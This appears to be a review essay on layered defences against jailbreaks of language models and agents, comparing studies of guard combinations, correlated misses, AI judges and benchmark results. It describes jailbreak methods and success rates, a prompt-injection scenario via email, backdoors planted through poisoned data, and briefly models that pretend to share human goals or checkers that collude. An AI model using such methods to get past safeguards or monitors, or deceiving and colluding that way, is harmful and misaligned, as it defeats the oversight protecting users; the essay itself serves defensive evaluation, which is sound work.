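These tests used different models and goals but the same five attacks that Luo and Han had used to choose the combinations. They didn't test the other 14 attacks against any defence. They chose the five because they worked on undefended models, which may have left out attacks that are good at bypassing particular filters. Each attack also had to work in a single message, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. Luo and Han also chose the best options at each stage before combining them, so they could have missed two mediocre defences that work well together.

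Errors by the automated judge could also make a success rate of 2% or 3% look noticeably higher or lower. Luo and Han compared its labels with their own on a sample that deliberately included doubtful cases, and the two agreed on 90% of answers from defended models. They left out the strongest commercial models because built-in safeguards already kept the success rates of these attacks close to zero in trial runs. The combinations may add much less protection to such models, at least against these attacks.

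### Two ways to make a model refuse

CASCADE's best combinations consist mainly of separate guards, but defences that change the model's own decision can combine differently. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 such defences and combinations on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that reads images as well as text.

They asked the model whether it would refuse or comply with each request, and took its probability of refusing, $p$. For both harmful and harmless requests, they then measured how far a defence moved the average:

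$$\text{mean shift} = E[p_{\text{defended}}] - E[p_{\text{undefended}}]$$

Long and colleagues also measured whether each defence widened the gap between the probabilities of refusing harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with an average probability of 0.4 and harmless ones with 0.2. One defence might raise these to 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the model more cautious about everything. They call this a "safety shift", and found it in safety reminders and safety training. Another defence might change them to 0.5 and 0.1, which makes the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart. They call this "harmfulness discrimination", and found it in methods that restate the request, for example by captioning the image or asking the model to analyse the user's intention. Random changes to the text or image had little effect of either kind.

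Long and colleagues expected a mixture of the two kinds to strike the best balance, because better discrimination can offset the extra refusals that a safety shift causes. They call a combination of defences with the *same* mechanism "inter-mechanism" and a mixed one "intra-mechanism", the reverse of what most readers would expect.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on two test sets. MOSSBench is the harder test of helpfulness because its harmless requests look suspicious.

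| Defence | Kind | MM-SafetyBench: harmful stopped | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful stopped | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety reminder | Shift | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Example exchanges in the prompt | Shift | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety fine-tuning | Shift | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Intention analysis | Discrimination | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
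| Examples and fine-tuning | Both shift | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Reminder and SafeDecoding | Both shift | 30% | 96% | 54% | 87% |
| Captions and intention analysis | Both discrimination | 9% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
| Reminder and intention analysis | Mixed | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning and intention analysis | Mixed | 28% | 97% | 43% | 78% |

Some of these pairs did much better than multiplication would predict. On MM-SafetyBench, examples in the prompt stopped 15% of harmful requests and fine-tuning stopped 20%. Two independent filters with those rates would have stopped about 32%, but combining the examples with fine-tuning stopped 60%. A likely reason is that both push the model towards refusing, and the two together can be enough when either alone is not. O'Brien and colleagues found that data filtering and circuit breaking also complemented each other when combined in one model.

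The order of defenses can matter too. In CASCADE, putting a self-reminder before examples of refusals cut attack success by 21.9%. The reverse order cut it by 30.5% but reduced usefulness more.

The case for mixing the two kinds is weaker than the theory suggests. On MM-SafetyBench, adding intention analysis to a reminder raised the share of harmful requests stopped from 12% to 36% without reducing helpfulness. But on MOSSBench, a same-kind pair, reminder and SafeDecoding, did slightly better than this mixed pair on both measures. Adding intention analysis to fine-tuning made both measures worse there, and with the larger 13-billion-parameter model it changed them by at most one point. Long and colleagues conclude that combining reminders with changes to the model, both of which are safety shifts, performed best most consistently. Mixed pairs often refuse fewer harmless requests than the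 strongest same-kind pairs, but they also stop fewer harmful ones, so they may just be a more moderate setting of the same trade-off.

None of these combinations made LLaVA-1.5 both safe and useful. The safest one replaced the image with a caption and added a reminder. It stopped 96% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench with the smaller model, but the model answered only 25% of the harmless ones. The study excluded external filters, so it doesn't show how these defences would perform with a guard model around them.

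### An attacker with several disguises

An attacker can try one attack after another, but CASCADE scores each attack separately and then averages the results. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a defense as failing on a harmful request if any of eleven attacks works. The attacks disguise the request, for example as mathematical notation, computer code or text inside an image. When WildGuard protected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time on average, but at least one attack worked for 77 of the 100 requests.

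WildGuard accepts only text, so it can't detect a request in an image. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the protected model transcribe any image and restate the disguised request in plain words before WildGuard checked it. In a stricter version, WildGuard also checked the text before it was restated.

They then added SemanticSmooth, which works like SmoothLLM but uses five paraphrases of the request instead of copies with typos. This second defence received only the requests that WildGuard had passed. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless but provocative test prompts that the whole system refused.

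| Defence | Requests lost to at least one attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 26% |
| SemanticSmooth | 81% | 24% |
| Restatement and WildGuard | 72% | 64% |
| Restatement, WildGuard and SemanticSmooth | 55% | 64% |
| Restatement and WildGuard with the extra check | 43% | about 84% |
| The same with SemanticSmooth | 30% | 84% |

This is good evidence for combining defences that work in different ways, because paraphrasing and restatement with WildGuard had nearly opposite weaknesses. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of the attack disguised as code from 59% to 2%, while restatement with WildGuard left it at 46%. Restatement with WildGuard did better on all ten other attacks, including the six that used images. Adding SemanticSmooth also left over-refusal unchanged in both setups, unlike a stricter guard or the extra check.

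In the first setup, the addition prevented 25 failures but caused 8 new ones, perhaps because five versions of a request give the model more chances to produce a harmful answer. The addition also requires the model to generate roughly five answers for every request that passes the guard.

Zhang and colleagues present the improvement as a direction for further work. They tested it with one guard and one model, and did not correct their statistics for multiple comparisons. Repeated runs of the strict version without SemanticSmooth ranged from 35% to 56%, so the improvement to 30% could be small or large.

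Over-refusal is the bigger obstacle to using such a system. None of the 30 configurations tested without SemanticSmooth, across five guards and two models, kept the any-attack success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the harmless prompts. In a separate run meant to reduce refusals, the system blocked a request only when WildGuard flagged both the restated text and the earlier version. The attacks then succeeded for 76% of requests, up from 61% when WildGuard judged only the restated text, and the system still refused 57% of the harmless prompts.

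## Do the layers fail on the same attacks?

The CASCADE results only suggest that guards miss the same attacks, because Luo and Han didn't measure the overlap directly. Two other studies from 2026 measured it, one for jailbreaks of a chatbot and one for the actions of AI agents. Both use φ, the correlation between two layers' misses.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, which they later revised heavily and renamed *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. The safeguards were a perplexity filter, a statistic that flags odd tokens, two linear probes (one on an early layer of the model, one on a middle layer), a guard model, a prompt that primes Vicuna to refuse, and a method like SmoothLLM. An automated search tried to get harmful answers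 for 100 goals, adapting to each safeguard separately. They ran it three times with different random choices.

Two safeguards can be weak on the same harmful goals without missing the same prompts. For example, two filters might both be weak on requests for phishing emails but miss different wordings, in which case stacking them would still help.

For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, φ on goals ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Some goals are easier than others whatever the safeguard, so a high φ doesn't by itself show that two safeguards share weaknesses. To measure how much correlation arises without any safeguards, Alotaibi and colleagues compared three runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The runs tended to succeed on the same goals, with φ values of 0.564, 0.637 and 0.658 for the three pairs of runs. The average, 0.620, is the "null", roughly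 the φ we would expect between two safeguards that had no effect.

The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair of safeguards, at 0.646, but this was only 0.026 above that average and within the range of the three comparisons. Ten of the fifteen pairs were below the average. The study therefore found no evidence that any pair shares a weakness beyond what the goals and the attack produce. The safeguards are still not independent, because the average correlation is about 0.6. Differences in difficulty between goals accounted for 71% of the correlation by one method and 83% by another, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

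Alotaibi and colleagues had expected another explanation, that one weakness in the model might defeat all seven safeguards, because they all surround the same model and its safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. They presented this as a finding in the original abstract, but in the revised version they say the data can't settle it, because the shared failures could also come from how the test prompts were written or from the automated grader. Settling it would require testing the same safeguards with a different model.

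### When two filters miss everything

To see whether the safeguards miss the same prompts, the researchers collected 800 finished attack prompts and sent each one to every safeguard and to the unprotected model. The perplexity filter and the early probe both let all 800 through, so each had a φ of 1.000 with the other and also with the unprotected model. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. All four had thresholds meant to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, and the attacks were written in fluent prose.

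This also limits the comparison with the null. Safeguards that hardly affect an attack will look like no safeguards, so the result is little evidence of whether two good filters share blind spots. The guard model, by contrast, had so few misses to compare that its φ with the others was close to zero. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is informative only where safeguards are weak.

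A layer can block many prompts yet add little protection. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because almost all of those prompts would have failed anyway.

### Attacking the whole stack

The researchers also attacked the safeguards as one system, in which any layer could block a request. The harmless prompts in the table resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording.

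| Protection for Vicuna | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 8% |
| Odd-token statistic | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Method like SmoothLLM | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

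The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six layers made no detectable difference to attack success but more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. The layers also interfered with each other, since the full stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no single layer had refused. It also refused 398 of 400 prompts from another harmless set, chosen because they tend to provoke refusals.

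Without the guard model, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against six layers combined, compared with 65% against the best of those layers alone. But none of the four pairs the researchers attacked did better than its stronger layer alone.

The estimate of how often the two probes fail together depends on the method. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against one and 75% against the other. If the probes failed independently, both would fail on about 55% of goals. When the researchers attacked each probe separately, both failed on 67%. When they attacked the pair as one system, it failed on 75%.

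Alotaibi and colleagues attribute such gaps between separate and joint tests to layers interacting. For the pairs, chance in the attack could explain most of the gap. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of goals, and with a φ of 0.620 they both succeed on only

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of them. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore appear to give 7 points of extra protection when tested separately, about the same as the gaps of 7 to 9 points for the four pairs. Whatever the cause, adding up separate tests makes a stack look safer than it is.

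### Rules and model judges

Both fixed rules and other models can check an AI agent's actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang compared the two on 1,119 labelled actions, such as computer commands. A correct check would block 560 of them. The rule layer searched each action for known dangerous patterns. Four language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, acted as judges, reading each action and giving a verdict.

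Judges tended to miss the same dangerous actions. Across the six pairs of judges, φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60. Between the rules and each judge, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none of these values differed significantly from zero.

Yang converts the results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If layer $i$ misses a share $p_i$ of dangerous actions and there are $k$ layers, the number is

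$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \ln p_i}$$

Two layers count as 2 if they fail independently, and as 1 if they have equal miss rates and always fail together. The two judges mentioned earlier each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed the same 5.2%, so they count as about 1.3.

| Combination | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 1.22–1.32 |
| An Anthropic judge and the OpenAI judge | 1.34–1.44 |
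| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 |

Four judges were therefore worth less than two independent layers. Using judges from different companies helped little, if at all. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each pairing of it with one of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers. Yang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that models from different companies agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

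Rules add a different kind of check, but they still have to detect the danger. On a test set about cloud services and user accounts, which the standard rules didn't cover, the rule layer missed 53% of dangerous actions. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth. A developer who tested only that layer would have seen a clear improvement, but the new rules added no protection to a system with a judge, because the judges already caught every action that the new rules caught.

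The results also depended on how Yang counted cases that a judge referred for human review. The correlations and the table above count them as misses, while the example of two judges that each missed 10.5% counts them as caught. Counting them as misses raised one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%, and switching between the two counts reversed five of the study's conclusions. Counting them as misses is more appropriate for companies that have nobody to do the reviewing.

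Yang says the study did not establish independence. A test meant to confirm independence failed, partly because there were too few joint misses for a precise estimate. Every layer missed most of the risky commands in a set from another team, and on that set the overlap between the rules' and judges' misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Yang also developed the rule layer and the three main test sets, so a replication by someone else would be valuable. The study did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks and who would look for actions that both the rules and the judge miss.

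Yang treats the original version of the paper by Alotaibi and colleagues, a seven-layer study, as the closest precedent, and notes that the judges' correlations are similar to the range of 0.30 to 0.75 reported there. This agreement means less since the paper's revision, which showed that a φ of about 0.6 can appear without any safeguards. Yang's tests used fixed actions, so chance in an attack can't explain the judges' shared misses, but differences in difficulty can explain an estimated 32% to 62% of them, depending on how Yang measured difficulty.

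Yang advises choosing layers that work in different ways and then testing the assembled system. The revised jailbreak study supports testing the whole system, but it found no correlations clear enough to guide the choice of layers, so the best evidence for mixing rules with judges comes from Yang.

### Common causes

Layers that look different can also fail for the same underlying reason. Dung and Mai, whose ten techniques fail together either one time in ten billion or one time in ten depending on their correlation, looked for such reasons among seven ways of making AI systems safe. These are broader than jailbreak filters and include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They considered seven conditions that could defeat several techniques at once:

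- Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
- AI systems that should check each other collude.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Models behave well in training but carry over the wrong lesson to new situations.

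Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model shared five of these weaknesses. All three are easy to add to the usual way of building models, which may be why they have so much in common. Debate and direct changes to a model's activations shared only the last one, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination, if developers can make them work together.

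Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call exploratory, rests on reasoning rather than measurement. They don't give the probability of any condition or of a technique failing under it. They also mark one technique, iterated amplification, as free of two weaknesses in their table, but write in the text that it may have them. Still, their list suggests possible causes of shared failure that a test of current filters could miss. For example, if a developer uses one model to train or check another, both may have trouble recognising the same harmful answer.

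### Can layers still slow an attacker down?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Alotaibi and colleagues report that other researchers have defeated at least one layered pipeline.

Defenders can reply that a layer can be useful even if attackers can beat it. It may force an attacker to spend more time and money, and every blocked attempt is a chance to notice the attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others, an attacker who needs 24 attempts has a 71% chance of triggering at least one.

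The results from Nasr and colleagues don't refute this reply. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day shouldn't count as secure in the way good encryption is, but needing a day on such a cluster could still deter a casual user.

There is some direct evidence that safeguards make attackers work harder. In Anthropic's first classifier contest, participants searched at length for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. Account locks would also have cut short most of the successful searches in the ProAct study if the attacker had only one account. In the seven-layer study, the search against the guard model evaluated 720 candidate prompts per goal and succeeded only 3% of the time.

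However, the same study shows that the effort needed to get past a safeguard can depend more on the choice of attack than on the safeguard. A different automated attacker, which evaluated only 24 candidates per goal, got past the guard model 19% of the time, though it did worse than the original search against everything else. A safeguard that makes one attack take a lot of effort may therefore leave open another that takes less.

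The two versions of the study also report different results on how hard it is to get past many weak layers at once. In the original, the search found no prompt that got past all six layers other than the guard model, even though separate tests suggested a success rate of 19%. In the revised version, which set the filters' thresholds differently, the attack succeeded 57% of the time. The original search may have failed because the stack is hard to beat, or only because the search was poor.

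There is even less evidence on detection, and neither correlation study measured how often an operator would notice an attack. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the safeguards triggers no alerts until they attack the real system. A stack that refuses 83% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects would also flag many innocent people for investigation. Extra layers help detection only if their alerts are accurate enough for someone to act on them.

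### Measuring diversity

Before claiming that two layers are diverse, a developer needs to run the same attacks against each, record which ones get through, and compare the number that get past both with the number expected if the layers failed independently. The developer should also run the attacks on the unprotected model, because some may fail without any defense. Counting those as blocked can make a layer look effective, and can make two layers that do nothing appear to stop the same attacks.

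If the attack involves chance, the developer has to run it more than twice on the unprotected model to find the null. On Llama-2, the first two runs gave a φ of 0.504, higher than that of any pair of safeguards, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. A third run brought the average down to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards were above that.

The better the layers are, the larger the test needed to measure how often they fail together. Two independent filters that each miss 3% of attacks would both miss about 0.09%, or roughly one attack in 1,100. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 attacks without a single joint miss. No developer could run enough attacks to confirm a rate of one in ten billion this way. The attacks would also have to be varied, since 3,000 versions of one idea would mostly test the same weakness.

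The developer should test several kinds of attack, including at least one by an attacker who knows about every layer and targets the whole system. The developer should also measure how many harmless requests the whole system refuses, because testing the layers separately missed more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that the seven-layer stack refused. To claim that the layers slow attackers down, the developer would have to measure the number of attempts, computing time and number of alerts before each successful attack, and find out how many of those alerts staff would act on.

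The results apply only to the tested combination of layers, model, settings and attackers, so the developer would have to repeat the tests if any of these changed. The model can also change without notice. Yang requested one version of Anthropic's Opus model, but the service supplied another for 50 of 112 batches, and usually only a field in the log showed the switch.

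## Which threats and failures fall between the categories?

Even a test of a whole stack of defences covers only the attacks the testers include. Some threats rarely appear in such tests, and most categories of defence offer no protection against a few of them.

The table compares ten threats with the four categories that Peng and colleagues name. "System-level" refers to the software, permissions and operation around the model. The first column includes filters on answers as well as on requests. "Tested" means someone has measured a defence against the threat, whether or not it worked. "Proposed" includes measures that companies already use without published results. "Can't apply" means an attacker can remove the defence. A dash means none of the work described here tests or proposes a defence, though one may exist elsewhere.

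| Threat | Prompt-level and filters | Model-level | Multi-agent | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn text | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Long conversations | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Harm split across sessions | — | — | — | Proposed |
| Encoded or non-text input | Tested | Tested | Proposed | — |
| Less-used languages | Tested | Tested | — | — |
| Hostile content read by an agent | Tested | Tested | Partly tested | Tested |
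| Fine-tuning by users | — | Tested | — | Proposed |
| Public weights | Can't apply | Tested | Can't apply | Can't apply |
| Poisoned training data | — | Tested | — | — |
| Manipulated reasoning | Proposed | Proposed | — | — |

The "partly tested" entry refers to Yang's AI judges, which checked dangerous actions but not ones that hostile content had caused.

Some of the dashes probably reflect which topics researchers have studied. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* reviews 85 papers. Among them, attack research outnumbers defence research by 3.9 to 1, and only about three papers concern agents that run code.

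### Two benchmarks of attacks and defences

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from five companies' usage policies. They then tested eight defences separately and all together: a self-reminder, a perplexity filter, a moderation filter, a method that erases parts of a prompt and checks what remains, three versions of Llama Guard, and Prompt Guard.

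The most successful attack, which starts from a known jailbreak template, got answers to 87% of the questions on average. Prompt Guard alone cut its success to zero, and all eight defences together did the same to every template-based attack. Attacks that write new, natural-sounding prompts were harder to stop. PAIR and TAP, in which one model keeps revising its request to another, still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time, and an attack that disguises the wording of the request succeeded 36% of the time.

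If the eight defences had failed independently, multiplying their separate effects would predict about 5% for PAIR and 9% for TAP. These rough estimates use averages over nine models, and differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Even so, adding more filters of these kinds seems to help least against the attacks that most need stopping.

In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection of 19 attacks, 29 defences, 19 ways of judging the answers and 342 harmful requests in 12 risk categories. They attacked 14 models but tested the defences only on Vicuna-7B. Their software can combine defences, but they report results only for each defence alone.

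Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average. The best defence, which deletes parts of a request and rechecks it, lowered the average to about 13%, but one attack still succeeded 52% of the time. A form of adversarial training cut the success rate of an attack that adapts over several turns from 77% to 1%, but a different attack succeeded 55% of the time. The perplexity filter stopped nearly all attacks that use optimised nonsense text, but the multi-turn attack still succeeded 55% of the time, although the paper's discussion gives 33%.

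Chen and colleagues conclude that defences need several layers. Their results fit that advice where two defences have opposite weaknesses. However, one attack that only rewords the request succeeded 54% of the time without a defence and at least 35% of the time against each of the 29 defences. A developer could therefore combine many of these defences and still be exposed to it.

Both benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed against the defences but not how many harmless requests the defences block, so an operator can't judge from either one whether a combination is worth using.

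### The thinnest rows

An attacker can spread a harmful project over several conversations that each look innocent, and filters usually judge one conversation at a time. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters take the conversation's history into account, but that history doesn't include earlier sessions. Anthropic monitors accounts for this problem by analysing summaries of separate interactions. There seems to be no published test of how much this monitoring catches. A person who uses several accounts or several companies' models may also leave no company with the full record.

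Agents with a lasting memory have a related weakness, since they may store hostile text in one session and act on it in another. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* warns that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually and that many steps may pass before anyone notices the effects.

Less-used languages have been tested more, but the results are poor. Chu and colleagues translated their questions into a language that is rare in training data. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers 76% of the time when the questions were translated, compared with 38% when they were not. On several weaker models, translation made the attack less likely to succeed, probably because those models understood the language badly. This gap can therefore widen as models improve.

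Seven of the eight defences barely helped, leaving the average attack success rate at 24% to 30%. The eighth, a perplexity filter, cut it to 4%, apparently because the model that calculates perplexity assigns the language itself a low probability. If so, the filter would also block honest users writing in that language.

The evidence on manipulated reasoning is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 50% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and 31% on Llama 3.1. They suggest that an attacker can lead a reasoning model to produce a step-by-step justification for complying with a harmful request. But attacks succeeded less often on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (21%) than on GPT-4.1 (36%), which doesn't reason before answering. The models differ in too many other ways, including the filters around them, for either comparison to show whether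 reasoning makes a model easier to attack.

Timm and colleagues report that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to notice the trick. They also recommend monitoring the hidden reasoning, which may reveal that a model is complying even when its answer is in code. It would be useful to know how well such a monitor works when the attacker has manipulated the reasoning it reads.

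The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues suggests that safety training may not remove a backdoor that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. An output filter might still catch the harmful answer, and narrow permissions would limit what a backdoored agent could do, but neither measure removes the backdoor.

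Poisoning can also change how vulnerable a model is to other attacks. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoned data made it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, and another study in which a backdoor made the model harder to copy. A developer who tests for each threat separately would miss such interactions.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

At least three parties control parts of the mailbox assistant from the earlier example.

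| Party | What it controls | What it often can't see or change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | Training, monitors inside the model, its own filters, customers' accounts | The tool's permissions and what happens after a command |
| The application's builder | System prompt, extra filters, choice of tools and access, users' accounts | Weights, activations, and often the full reasoning |
| The tool's owner, here the mail service | The permissions on offer, sending limits, logs of messages | The conversation that led to a command |

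An attack can succeed even when each party has tested its own part and got a good result. Suppose the maker finds that the model resists most hidden instructions, the builder finds that its filter catches most harmful requests from users, and the mail service checks that every command comes with a valid login. A hidden instruction in an email could still fool the model. The builder's filter might never check the email, and the mail service would accept the command because the application's login is valid. None of the three would have tested a hostile email from its arrival to the forwarded reply.

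The builder is usually best placed to run that test, because it chose the parts and can assemble them. But it may be a small firm without much security expertise, and the model can change without notice, as it did in Yang's tests. The model's maker has more expertise but can't try every application that customers build.

Better cooperation would close some of this gap. Model makers could announce changes and share warnings from their monitors. Mail services could offer narrower permissions, such as permission to reply only to existing contacts. The builder would still have to test the finished assistant.

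### The AI Security Leaderboard

Responsibility is also divided among the makers of competing models. If one company's safeguards stop someone seeking help with a weapon, that person can try another company's model. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, by Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how much protection varies between models.

They collected 67 jailbreak components from research papers, code collections and online communities, along with a few of their own. These can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled. The 360 harmful goals covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 goals in each of the five domains.

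Testing ran in three stages to save money. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 goals, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain and model.

The table gives the results for the four companies' flagship models as of mid-July 2026.

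| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

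Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but the test recorded only each system's outputs, so it can't show which layer stopped an attack or how much the model's own training contributed.

Finding no universal jailbreaks also doesn't rule them out. If the random sample was representative, finding none in 1,000 combinations is compatible with up to about 0.3% of all combinations working, which could be 300,000 of them. The test also left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which the team expects to do better against the most robust systems. It didn't cover agents or models with public weights.

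The report proposes a minimum standard based on the same components. A developer's safeguards should prevent any known or easily discovered combination of those components from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means the developer has left out protections that competitors already use. That makes it a reasonable minimum, especially because it measures the result and lets developers choose their safeguards. The standard applies to what the developer supplies, so an application could still add a dangerous tool to a model that passes.

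### What counts as a successful attack?

Many benchmarks count an attack as successful when the model answers, even if the answer would help nobody do harm. Before Chu and colleagues applied any attack, the models they tested answered 42% of the forbidden questions. The rate was 3% for illegal activities, but 86% for political activities and 94% for a category about disclosing the use of AI. Companies' policies restrict these uses, but few people would consider an answer about political campaigning as serious as working malware. An average over all 16 categories is therefore a poor measure of serious harm.

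Even a detailed answer on a dangerous subject may be wrong. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant but didn't check whether the instructions would work. They cite recent research in which jailbreaks reduced the most capable models' accuracy little or not at all. Cunningham and colleagues found large losses in accuracy with some of the disguises that got past Anthropic's classifiers, so the loss may depend on the attack as well as the model.

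Researchers rarely have time to read every answer, so they use automated judges, which can disagree widely. Chen and colleagues gave 19 judges the answers that Vicuna-7B produced under each attack. For the PAIR attack, estimates of the success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. The benchmark reports the average, 74%, although 12 of the 19 estimates were between 94% and 98%. For requests in less-used languages, the estimates ranged from 0% to 95%, so it is hard to tell whether any defence against such requests works.

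A majority of judges can make the same mistake, as Yang's results on shared misses suggest. Chen and colleagues propose a judge in which several model instances debate the answer, as a step towards an objective standard. That judge produced one of the 2% figures for PAIR, but comparing it with other judges can't show whether it is more accurate or just more lenient.

Comparing automated judges with human labellers is more informative. Timm and colleagues had their red-teamers label 600 answers, and pairs of labellers mostly agreed. The automated judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. The team says these errors don't change its overall conclusions, which seems right for the large differences between companies.

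The judge's errors matter more near the 75% threshold. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on 90% of goals will appear to work on about 69% and won't count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33%, and at that rate even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67%. The judge can't miss that many successes from every jailbreak, because the team found ten universal ones for biology in Grok 4.3. But missed successes may partly explain why the team found none for biology in Grok 4.5.

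### Which gaps could another layer close?

Another layer can help when some part of the system that the defender controls receives enough evidence to recognise the attack. In a long conversation, for example, a filter could read the whole exchange instead of single messages. For encoded text, images and less-used languages, the defender can have a capable model restate the request before a guard checks it, as Zhang and colleagues did, though this caused many more needless refusals. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would add evidence that is unavailable to filters on the question and answer.

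Another gap appears when someone spreads a harmful project over several companies' models, because no single company's filter can examine the whole project. The companies would have to share information about misuse, which could expose innocent users' private conversations, or maintain similar minimum protections so that an attacker gains less by switching between them.

The developer has to address the risks of public weights before release, by withholding dangerous material from training or not publishing the weights. To guard against poisoned data, the developer needs to know where the data came from and who could have altered it. Fine-tuning by customers is easier to control if the model stays on the provider's computers, because the provider can screen the training examples, test the altered model and keep its own filters in place.

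Adding layers of defense doesn't fix a flawed test. Developers need to measure their automated judges' errors against human labels, and someone needs the access and authority to test a tool-using assistant from end to end.
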